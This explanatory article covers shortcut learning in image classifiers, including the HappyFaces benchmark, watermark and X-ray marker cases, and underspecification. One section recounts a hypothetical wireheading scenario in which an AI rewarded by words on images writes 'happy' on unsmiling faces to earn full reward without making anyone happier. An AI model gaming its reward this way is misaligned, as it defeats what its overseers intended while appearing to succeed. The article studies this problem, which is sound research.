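# Shortcut Learning in Image Classifiers Trained on Spuriously Correlated Labels

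## The happy and sad faces example

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning program learns a rule that predicts the labels in its training data but is not the rule its designers intended. Image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories, are prone to it. In a simple artificial example, a developer trains a classifier on photographs of faces, with the smiling faces labeled "happy" and the others labeled "sad". Every photograph of a smiling face also contains the word "HAPPY", and every other photograph contains the word "SAD".

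The classifier then receives a new photograph of an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" written across it. It can answer "happy", which fits the word, or "sad", which fits the expression. The correct answer depends on whether the developer wanted to detect moods or extract text from images. A developer could have used the same training photographs and labels for either purpose.

The word and the expression are both cues, which are properties of an image that a classifier can use to predict the label. If the developer intended the classifier to use the expression, a rule based on the word is a shortcut. The link between word and label is then a spurious correlation because it holds in the training photographs but can fail elsewhere. A smiling face marked "HAPPY" is an aligned image because its cues point to the same label, while the new photograph is a conflict image because its cues point to different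 labels.

### How a classifier learns from the faces

A digital photograph is a grid of coloured points, and a computer stores each point as three numbers, for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes in these numbers and returns a prediction. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. A network's parameters, often millions of numbers, determine what it computes. They start out more or less arbitrary and change during training.

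The network can be divided into two parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns the photograph into a much shorter list of numbers. After training, some of these numbers might depend on the curve of a mouth, and others on the strokes of the letter H. The head, which is the last layer or layers, combines the numbers into a prediction, such as a probability of 0.9 that the label is "happy". A network with one head is called a single-head classifier, and it makes one such prediction per photograph.

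Training needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are, and this is the loss. For a single photograph the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Take a smiling face labelled "happy". If the network gives "happy" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.5, a coin toss, it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes cost a great deal. The loss for the whole training set is the average over its n photographs:

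L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, xᵢ for a photograph and yᵢ for its label. Gradient descent is the procedure that makes this number small. The computer works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss and how steeply. It then moves all the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, called the gradient, and α sets the length of the step. In practice, the computer estimates the slopes from a small batch of photographs at a time and repeats the step thousands of times. The goal is to minimise the average error on the labelled data. Researchers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and a plainer name is ordinary training.

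The loss formula contains photographs, labels and probabilities, but no term for the reason behind a prediction. A network that uses the word and a network that uses the mouth can both push the loss on these photographs towards zero, and nothing directs gradient descent towards the network that uses the mouth.

Developers routinely measure a network's accuracy on a held-out test set, the labelled photographs that they set aside before training. This check catches a network that has merely memorised its training photographs, but it does not catch the shortcut. The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so their words also match the expressions, and a network that uses only the words scores 100%.

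### The HappyFaces benchmark

The company Aligned AI (2022) turned the example into a public benchmark called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Entrants work with three sets of faces. In the labelled set, word and expression always agree. The unlabelled set includes all four combinations of word and expression, and the validation set, used to measure results, contains them in equal numbers. The company also withheld a test set of similar composition.

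| Word | Expression | Kind of image | Answer by the word | Answer by the expression | In the labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAPPY | smiling | aligned | happy | happy | yes |
| SAD | not smiling | aligned | sad | sad | yes |
| HAPPY | not smiling | conflict | happy | sad | no |
| SAD | smiling | conflict | sad | happy | no |

The labelled photographs represent source data, the images a developer trains on, and the unlabelled ones represent target data, the images the classifier is later used on. Unusually, an entrant must produce two classifiers, one based on the word and one based on the expression, from labels that don't distinguish between the two. The entrant's algorithm may use the unlabelled photographs, but it must not receive any direct or indirect information about which combination of word and expression each one shows.

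A person is then meant to resolve the ambiguity by answering a single question about an ambiguous face. Aligned AI distinguished this from the more common practice of asking a human to label an unusual image. The answer here applies to more than one photograph because it shows which of the two rules the labels stood for.

A commenter on Aligned AI's post objected that this looked more like clustering than a test of robustness to new conditions. One could sort the unlabelled photographs into four clusters, use the labelled ones to identify the two aligned clusters, and get both classifiers from the two ways of assigning the other two. That seems a fair description of the data, but finding those four clusters is difficult. Photographs of faces also differ in lighting, hair and head angle, and an algorithm without labels has no obvious reason to sort by smiles.

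How hard the task is depends on how many conflict images the unlabelled set contains. Their share is the mix rate. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define it as the probability that the rules in question disagree on an image drawn from the target data. For the faces this comes to

r = P(word and expression point to different labels)

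The labelled set has a mix rate of 0%, and the validation set has a mix rate of 50%. The experimenter can choose any mix rate for the unlabelled set. At 10%, for example, a thousand unlabelled photographs include a hundred conflict images. When half the faces smile and half the words read "HAPPY", the correlation between the two cues is 1 − 2r, where r is the mix rate. The correlation is 1 when the cues always agree, 0 at a mix rate of 50%, and −1 when they never agree.

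Aligned AI set two measures of success, and both reward algorithms that manage with few conflict images. One is the lowest mix rate at which the word classifier and the expression classifier each get more than 90% of the test images right. The other is the average performance s(r) as the mix rate of the unlabelled set runs from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect algorithm scores 1:

A = (1/0.3) ∫ s(r) dr, taken from r = 0 to r = 0.3

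These scores should be compared with a baseline of 75%, not 50%. On a balanced set, two classifiers that get every aligned image right and guess at random on every conflict image would each score 75%. Two classifiers that both follow the word rule would also average 75%, since the one meant to classify words would always be right and the one meant to classify expressions would be right half the time. That second pair would still fail the 90% measure, because that measure applies to each classifier separately. Aligned AI's method reached 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903 over the range.

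The choice of range is debatable. At the lower end, the unlabelled set contains no conflict images, so it cannot help anyone separate the cues. The upper end is well below 50%, which is roughly where DivDis, the rival algorithm in the company's comparison, works best. The measure therefore favours methods built for low mix rates, and Aligned AI had entered a version of its own method tuned for them. Still, the company reasoned sensibly that an algorithm is more impressive if it needs fewer conflict images, and that ideally one would be enough.

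Aligned AI predicted that an ordinary network "might" call the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" happy, because "the text is more prominent than the expression". The text of the post contains no result for a single-head classifier trained on HappyFaces, and the methods it compares all try to produce two classifiers.

The closest experiment from the same company used different images. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman trained one ordinary classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days, and concluded that it had learned to classify the images by brightness. They showed rows of sorted images but gave no accuracy figures.

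### Where the example came from

The happy and sad faces example was originally about an AI system that takes actions rather than only classifying images. Stuart Armstrong, a co-founder of the project and formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described it in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the podcast AXRP, and called it a toy model of wireheading. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use that term for an AI that manipulates its own reward or feedback instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They add that the channel used to measure something is usually much smaller than the thing itself, and that the AI takes over the channel.

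In Armstrong's version, the AI's reward depends on images labeled "happy" and "sad". At first the words on the images match the facial expressions, so it makes no difference whether the reward tracks the words or the expressions. The AI then gains the ability to change the text on the images it produces, and it produces unsmiling faces with "happy" written on them. If the reward tracks the words, the AI gets the full reward without making anyone happier.

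Armstrong calls the turning point model splintering, the moment when features that used to occur together stop doing so and a concept built on them becomes unclear. Franklin and colleagues illustrate it with the old definition of death as the stopping of the heart. The definition worked while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain all occurred together, but a police AI that relied on it today would arrest heart transplant surgeons.

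HappyFaces reproduces only part of this scenario. No AI in the benchmark earns a reward or edits a picture, and the conflict images are already in the unlabelled set. A good score therefore shows that an algorithm can find both interpretations of its labels, but not that an AI able to tamper would choose the right one. Armstrong said in the AXRP interview that his team started with image classification because the theory had reached the point of needing practical results, and that he did not think image classification was especially relevant to the larger problem.

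### Complete and incomplete correlation

In the labelled HappyFaces photographs, the word always matches the expression. This is a complete correlation, meaning a spurious correlation with no exceptions in the labelled training data. Most research on shortcuts has studied the milder case of incomplete correlation, in which at least a few labelled images break the pattern.

The standard example of the milder case is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They combined photographs of birds from one collection with water or land backgrounds from another. The label is either waterbird or landbird. Waterbirds appear mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land, but all four combinations occur in the training set. It has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56.

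A classifier that uses only the background gets all 56 of those images wrong, along with every landbird on water, so its accuracy on the training set cannot exceed 98.8%. These errors raise the loss, and a rule based on the bird itself can do better. In HappyFaces, the rule based on the word makes no errors on the labelled set, so no other rule can fit the labels better. A developer who suspects trouble in Waterbirds can also look up the exceptions and give them more weight in training, which is impossible in HappyFaces because the correlation is complete.

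In the statistical terms used by Daniels and colleagues, a correlation is complete when the rules have a correlation coefficient of exactly 1 with each other on the source data, and it becomes a practical problem when that coefficient falls below 1 on the target data. The mix rate is then zero in the labelled data and above zero in the images met in use.

A comment under the HappyFaces post suggested filtering Waterbirds until the correlation was perfect, which would give an equally hard test with more natural pictures. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which introduced DivDis, used such a version. Daniels and colleagues call it Waterbirds-CC, for complete correlation. Its labelled images show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, and the mismatched birds appear only among the target images.

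Other groups have copied the face-and-word design. In EffiSciences' public competition *Robustness to distribution changes and ambiguity* (2023), the organisers wrote "old" or "young" across photographs of faces. They supplied 20,000 labelled images in which the word always matched the person's age, and about 70,000 unlabelled images in which it matched half the time. Contestants could submit several sets of answers to the leaderboard to find out whether the organisers wanted the images classified by face or by word.

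## How labels become tied to irrelevant marks in real datasets

Aligned AI and EffiSciences wrote words across faces on purpose, but in real datasets labels usually become linked to irrelevant marks by accident. This can happen when photographers stamp copyright lines on pictures of horses, one hospital sees sicker patients than another, or a doctor treats a collapsed lung before ordering the X-ray. Most of these correlations have exceptions, unlike the one in HappyFaces, but classifiers have used the marks anyway. Researchers typically discovered this only by running a check other than the usual test on held-out images.

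### Written marks

The closest real counterpart to the word "HAPPY" is a line of text on photographs of horses. PASCAL VOC 2007 is a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories, including "horse", that researchers long used to compare image classifiers. Its makers collected the pictures automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports such a watermark on about a fifth of the horse images. (Clever Hans was a horse of around 1900 that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.) People rarely look at every picture in a dataset that large, and the watermark had gone unnoticed.

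Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers that both scored well on horses. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that describes an image by statistics of its small patches. The other was a deep neural network, trained first on other photographs and then adjusted on PASCAL VOC. To see what each one used, they made heatmaps, which colour every pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their method starts from the classifier's score for "horse", f(x), and passes it backwards through the computation, dividing it at each step among the inputs. In the end each pixel p holds a share Rₚ, and the shares add up to the score:

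Σ Rₚ = f(x)

The largest shares fell on the horse and its rider for the deep network, but on the lower left corner, where the tag was, for the Fisher vector classifier.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a classifier uses as evidence, but not how the prediction would change without them, so the researchers also edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the deep network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". The classifier that relied on the tag was therefore not the neural network, although people often retell the case as if it were.

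The deep network also had a shortcut, which the researchers missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They then used a program to group similar heatmaps. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses fell into groups that corresponded to the horse and rider, the hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag on upright pictures, and the tag on wide ones. In one group of the deep network's heatmaps for aeroplanes, the evidence lay along the borders of the image. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others, and around aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. Finding a shortcut by looking at heatmaps depends on the viewer noticing that a pattern is strange, and few people would suspect evidence that appears to lie in the sky.

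A similar mark appears in ImageNet, a collection of photographs widely used to train and compare image classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many training pictures in the category "carton" have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle. The characters name carton factories or people to contact there, so the pictures were probably advertisements. None of the cartons in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a standard network, classified only 48% of those cartons correctly, compared with 76% of images overall. In this case, the ordinary test results hinted at the problem, but a low score in one category out of a thousand has many possible explanations.

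Li and colleagues tested whether classifiers had linked a Chinese watermark to the "carton" label by pasting a transparent one onto every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across the models they tested was 10.7 percentage points. But ResNet-50's accuracy on images of cartons rose by 40 points. This rise is better evidence of the link than the overall fall, because a watermark that only covered part of the picture would have made cartons harder to recognise too.

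Confusion with cartons probably explains only part of the overall loss, because ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by about 7.6 points while its accuracy fell by 26.7. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, found that the characters affect other categories as well. They pasted random strings of seven Chinese characters onto 998 ImageNet photographs and ran the images through 20 networks, using Latin letters, Hindi letters and numerals as controls. The controls mainly affected text-related categories, such as "web site" and "book jacket", while the Chinese characters affected "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese characters.

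Cutting out or pasting in a mark is the most direct of these tests because it changes one thing and measures the result, but someone has to suspect the mark first. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a study of such edits, makes the same point about whole sets of them, since real images contain several shortcuts and any set of edits covers only some.

Written marks have also misled classifiers in medicine. In 2020 many groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of dataset these groups had used. It combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, which other researchers had gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because all the positive images came from one source and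 all the negative images from the other, any consistent difference between the sources was completely correlated with the label.

One difference between the sources was the style of the laterality marker, a letter or token that radiographers put in the picture to show which side of the body is which. Heatmaps of the trained networks often highlighted these markers, the edges of the image, and arrows that journal authors had drawn on the X-rays.

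To check the heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Going by their reported p-values, none of these lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. The figures come from a single pair of X-rays, so they show how strongly the network could respond to a marker but not how often it did.

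The same researchers also tested their networks on X-rays from another site, in the Valencia region of Spain, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance. This drop alone doesn't prove that a shortcut was to blame, because the Spanish cases could have been harder. X-rays that doctors choose for publication may show clearer signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, and the drop remained. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on held-out images from Spain and poorly on the original dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region.

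Testing on data from elsewhere can also overstate a classifier's performance, because some shortcuts work in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' shoulders sat higher in positive images than in negative ones in both datasets. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top of the picture raised its log odds by 6.57. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease, even though the networks kept half of their performance on images from Spain.

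### Traces of the hospital, scanner and camera

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that an X-ray contains signs of its hospital almost everywhere, which makes them harder to see and cover up than a marker. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai images showed inpatients who were too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed because the software that labeled Mount Sinai's images from radiology reports counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

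The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the disease than to one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. A program that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital reached 0.861 on the same mixture of Mount Sinai and NIH images.

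The problem also shows up without the Indiana data. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients from the same hospital.

A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have helped much, because many other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

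The problem can still arise when a classifier is trained and used in a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The researchers noticed the reversed colours only when they inspected the images by hand.

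This shows that the hospital was an available cue, but the hospitals also differed in their patients and labels. Zech and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that varied only how strongly the hospital predicted the disease. They drew five training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but split the cases differently between the hospitals in each set.

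| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on held-out images from the training hospitals and the worse it tended to do on images from Indiana. A developer who chose among the five networks using the held-out images would have picked the one that did worst on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in performance between the training hospitals and Indiana was statistically significant for all four uneven splits and absent for the even one.

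More recent work has found the same weakness with marks that people cannot see. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) used magnetic resonance images from more than 900 breast cancer patients to train networks to tell image slices that contain a tumour from slices that don't. Some scanners had a magnetic field strength of 1.5 tesla and others 3 tesla, and the researchers report that images from the two look the same to the eye. In the training and validation sets, every tumour slice came from one kind of scanner and every tumour-free slice from the other, while the test set had no such link. A ResNet-50 and a newer design, a vision transformer, each scored 99% on the validation images but only 52% and 55% on the test images, close to guessing. Networks trained on randomly divided data scored between 77% and 82%.

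Turning images upside down had the same effect. When the tumour slices faced up in the training data and the others faced down, both networks scored 100% in validation and 52% on the test. Won and colleagues repeated the experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. When they tied the label to the patients' ethnicity, menopausal status or planned type of surgery, test accuracy stayed at about 70% or higher. So a complete correlation ruined the classifier only when the cue was also easy to pick up from the image.

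SpurBreast does not measure how often such datasets occur, because Won and colleagues arranged the correlations themselves. It does show what the usual checks would miss in one. A person looking through the images would see nothing wrong, and a heatmap would be of little use for a difference that affects the whole image. Won and colleagues could study field strength because the hospital had recorded it for every patient.

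Ordinary photographs contain similar traces of the camera and of later processing. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that these traces influence which pictures a vision encoder treats as similar. A vision encoder is a model that is trained on a very large image collection and then reused for many tasks. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) argue that encoders respond to these traces because different subjects tend to be photographed with different equipment and settings. For example, in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

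Researchers measured the link between an ImageNet image's category and its JPEG compression, which shrinks the file and leaves faint distortions. They used Cramér's V, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when one determines the other. The correlations were weak, at 0.047 for the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 for a larger one. Still, networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression, although their training also differed in minor ways.

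To rule out such differences, Stojnić and colleagues compressed the ImageNet photographs again. They assigned each category one of 22 compression settings and varied the share of images that received their category's setting instead of a random one. As that share grew, a ResNet-50 trained on the images did worse on the original validation photographs but better on validation photographs compressed in the same way as the training set. Testing on held-out images with the same correlation can again hide the model's reliance on a shortcut, and here the cue is largely invisible.

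The test for the shortcut had two stages. The first checked whether a simple classifier could recover the compression setting from the backbone's output. If it can, the output contains this information, but the network may not use it to recognise objects. The second stage therefore classified each test image by its most similar labelled images, in two runs. In one run, the labelled images of the correct category had the same compression as the test image, and in the other, the images of the wrong categories did. The difference in accuracy between the runs measures how much compression affects the predicted category, and it grew with the correlation in the training data. The test requires a known property that researchers can change, which is easy for compression but hard for cameras, so the camera test used photographs of the same subjects taken with different kinds of device.

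The harm these traces do in everyday use is less clear. A network trained on the original ImageNet was only mildly sensitive to compression. Training with blurred, greyed and recoloured copies of the images, which weakens the traces, raised accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. Part of that gain may not come from weakening the traces, though, because the same changes also discourage a network from relying on colour and fine texture.

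### Traces of treatment and of the labelling itself

Some marks result from the disease, such as the equipment used to treat it. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. Patients are X-rayed again after treatment, so many X-rays labeled "pneumothorax" also show a drain. A classifier that relies on drains will therefore tend to find patients who have already been treated and are usually out of danger, rather than untreated patients, who could die.

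Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, found this problem in a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the cases of pneumothorax (collapsed lung) it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain and found one in 80%. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Because most cases had a drain, the overall figure hid the weaker performance on cases without one.

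Splitting the results by subgroup does not prove that the network used the drain. An early or small pneumothorax may be both harder to see and less likely to need a drain, and the researchers noted that the labels were more reliable for cases with drains. Later evidence makes the shortcut explanation more likely. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax classifiers performed differently for men and women, who had drains at different rates. After the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in performance was no longer statistically significant.

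Testing at another hospital could miss this shortcut. Zech and colleagues pointed out that doctors everywhere use drains, so a classifier that detects them may do well at many hospitals. It would then fail in an emergency department, where patients arrive without a drain. A test at a new site can reveal the shortcut only if the correlation doesn't hold there, and it may still hold at a hospital with the same medical routines.

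Splitting the results also requires subgroup labels, which public datasets often lack. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) studies the drain shortcut in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays without labels for drains. The researchers trained a second network to detect drains, which reached an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, and they discarded all X-rays for which its predictions were uncertain. Errors in such labels mix the subgroups and can make a shortcut look smaller than it is.

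The labelling procedure itself can help create a spurious correlation, as it did in a dataset described by Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2025) in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*. Microscope images of tissue are too large for a network to process whole, so developers cut them into small squares and label a square "tumour" if at least one of its pixels shows tumour. In this dataset, the squares with tumour were mostly full of tissue, while those without were mostly empty background, so the amount of tissue became a cue for the label.

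A network trained in the ordinary way had an accuracy of about 93.5%, averaged over the two labels. The researchers then split the squares into four groups, by label and by whether they contained much or little tissue. Accuracy on the worst group was 63.75% when the dividing line was 10% tissue, and 48.94% when it was 3%. The researchers were particularly concerned about tumour squares with little tissue, which include the edges of tumours, where a surgeon has to decide how much to remove.

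Software can search for subgroups that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used software to cluster the pneumothorax cases by the outputs of the network's backbone, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, a difference that a person looking at both clusters would probably have noticed. The same method failed on bone X-rays, where images with metal implants, a known subgroup, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

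*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises another objection to clustering. Training encourages networks to discard differences that don't matter for the task, such as small variations between scanners, so clusters based on a network's internal representations may not reveal them. This seems less of a problem for shortcuts than for other kinds of error, because a network that relies on a cue has to retain information about it. In the experiments by Stojnić and colleagues, a network trained on the original photographs gradually lost information about compression in its later layers, while one trained with a strong correlation between compression and label retained it to the end.

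Both clustering and splitting by subgroup need test images in which the mark and the label disagree. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had such images because a fifth of the pneumothorax cases had no drain. In the original COVID-19 dataset, all the negative X-rays came from the NIH and all the positive ones from the other source, so DeGrave and colleagues had to make such images by swapping the markers, or get X-rays from somewhere else.

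## Why the training data cannot settle which rule is meant

When every labelled image is aligned, a rule based on the word and a rule based on the expression give the same answer for every image, so the labels contain no information about which rule the developer meant. Researchers call this underspecification, where several solutions fit the available information equally well. For example, if we know only that x + y = 10, then x = 3 and x = 8 are equally good answers, and repeating the equation does not narrow the choice.

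### The set of near-optimal rules

Lee and colleagues, who introduced DivDis, gave the idea a formal definition. Let p be the source of the training data, which means a probability distribution over images and their labels. Let F be the collection of rules that a classifier could learn, and let Lₚ(f) be the average error of a rule f on images from p. For a small number ε, Lee and colleagues define the ε-optimal set as all the rules whose average error is at most ε:

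F(ε) = { f ∈ F : Lₚ(f) ≤ ε }

If error means the share of wrong answers, the word rule and the expression rule both have an error of exactly 0 on the HappyFaces source data. Both therefore belong to the set even at ε = 0, the strictest setting. (With the logarithmic loss a real network needs an ε slightly above 0, because it never gives any label a probability of exactly 1.)

A held-out set from the same source cannot separate the members of this set. In a task with two labels, whenever two rules f and g disagree about an image, one of them must be wrong. They can therefore disagree no more often than their errors allow:

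P(f and g disagree on a source image) ≤ Lₚ(f) + Lₚ(g) ≤ 2ε

At ε = 1%, any two rules in the set disagree on at most 2% of source images. At ε = 0 they essentially never disagree, so the word rule and the expression rule both score 100% on the held-out images, no matter how many there are.

### What the word rule scores on other images

The two rules assign different labels to conflict images. Suppose the developer meant the rule based on expression. The table shows the number of images of each kind among 1,000 faces, assuming that half the faces smile and the two kinds of conflict image are equally common.

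| Image | Correct label | Answer by the word | Mix rate 0% | Mix rate 10% | Mix rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, "HAPPY" | happy | happy | 500 | 450 | 250 |
| Not smiling, "SAD" | sad | sad | 500 | 450 | 250 |
| Smiling, "SAD" | happy | sad | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Not smiling, "HAPPY" | sad | happy | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| **Accuracy of the word rule** | | | **100%** | **90%** | **50%** |

The word rule is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflict image, so its accuracy is 1 − r, where r is the mix rate. If the developer meant the word instead, the expression rule would have the same accuracy.

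A classifier can average 90% accuracy and still get every image wrong in some combinations of label and cue, if those combinations make up one tenth of the images. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the classifier handles worst. For the word rule, this is 0% at any mix rate above zero.

The 75% baseline for HappyFaces follows from the same arithmetic. If two classifiers both follow the word, their average accuracy is 1 − r/2, where r is the mix rate. This is 75% on the balanced validation set, where r is 50%. On a validation set with a mix rate of 10%, the same pair would average 95% without having learned anything about expressions.

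### Why more images of the same kind do not help

Collecting more data usually improves a classifier, but more aligned images cannot help anyone choose between these two rules. Bayes' theorem shows why. It gives the odds that the word rule is the intended one, after someone has seen the labels:

odds after = odds before × P(labels | word rule) / P(labels | expression rule)

Both rules predict every label correctly, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Someone who started with three-to-one odds in favour of the expression rule would still have those odds after a million photographs on which the rules agree. Extra images do rule out other candidate rules. In a small collection, the smiling people might all happen to be outdoors, but a larger one would probably include some smiles indoors.

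D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give an example from epidemiology in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D. Case counts from this period are enough to estimate β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow by about 10% a day at first both when β = 0.3 and D = 5 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20. But in the model, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and about 30% at the peak of the second.

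Better counts from the same early weeks would make the 10% figure more precise but leave the forecast just as uncertain. Epidemiologists therefore use outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious. For an image classifier, one labelled conflict image could serve this purpose. Lee and colleagues use the example of a classifier trained on cows on grass and camels on sand, where the label on one image of a cow in the desert would show whether the animal or the background determines the class.

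A developer might hope that a large random sample would include such an exception anyway. If one source image in a thousand is a conflict image, the chance that 1,000 random images contain none is

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If one image in 1,000 breaks the correlation, more than a third of random samples of 1,000 images will contain no such conflict image, so the correlation will look complete although it isn't. With 3,000 images, the chance of seeing no conflict image falls to about 5%. Even when a sample contains a conflict image, it is easy to overlook. If 1% of the labels are wrong, 1,000 images include about ten wrong labels and one conflict image, which looks like another labeling mistake. The rate of conflict images in the source data is also a poor guide to the rate in use, where half the images could be conflict images.

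### More than two rules fit

People notice that the word and the expression each match the HappyFaces labels, but many other rules fit the labels too. "HAPPY" has five letters and "SAD" has three, so a classifier could use the length of the word. It could also use the amount of ink or check for the letter P.

Rules can combine the cues as well. Two cues with two values each make four kinds of image, and the labels fix the answer for only two of them. A rule can treat each kind of conflict image as happy or sad and still fit the labels perfectly, which makes four possible rules:

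| Rule | Not smiling, "HAPPY" | Smiling, "SAD" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the word | happy | sad |
| Follow the expression | sad | happy |
| "Happy" only if both cues are happy | sad | sad |
| "Happy" if either cue is happy | happy | happy |

With three completely correlated cues, there are eight kinds of image. Six of them have no label, so the number of rules that fit the training data rises to 2⁶ = 64.

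This complicates Aligned AI's plan to identify the intended rule with a single question. If a person calls the unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" sad, that excludes the word rule but leaves the expression rule and the rule that requires both cues. Identifying the intended rule among the four takes two answers, one for each kind of conflict image. One question is enough only if an algorithm has already narrowed the choice to the word and the expression.

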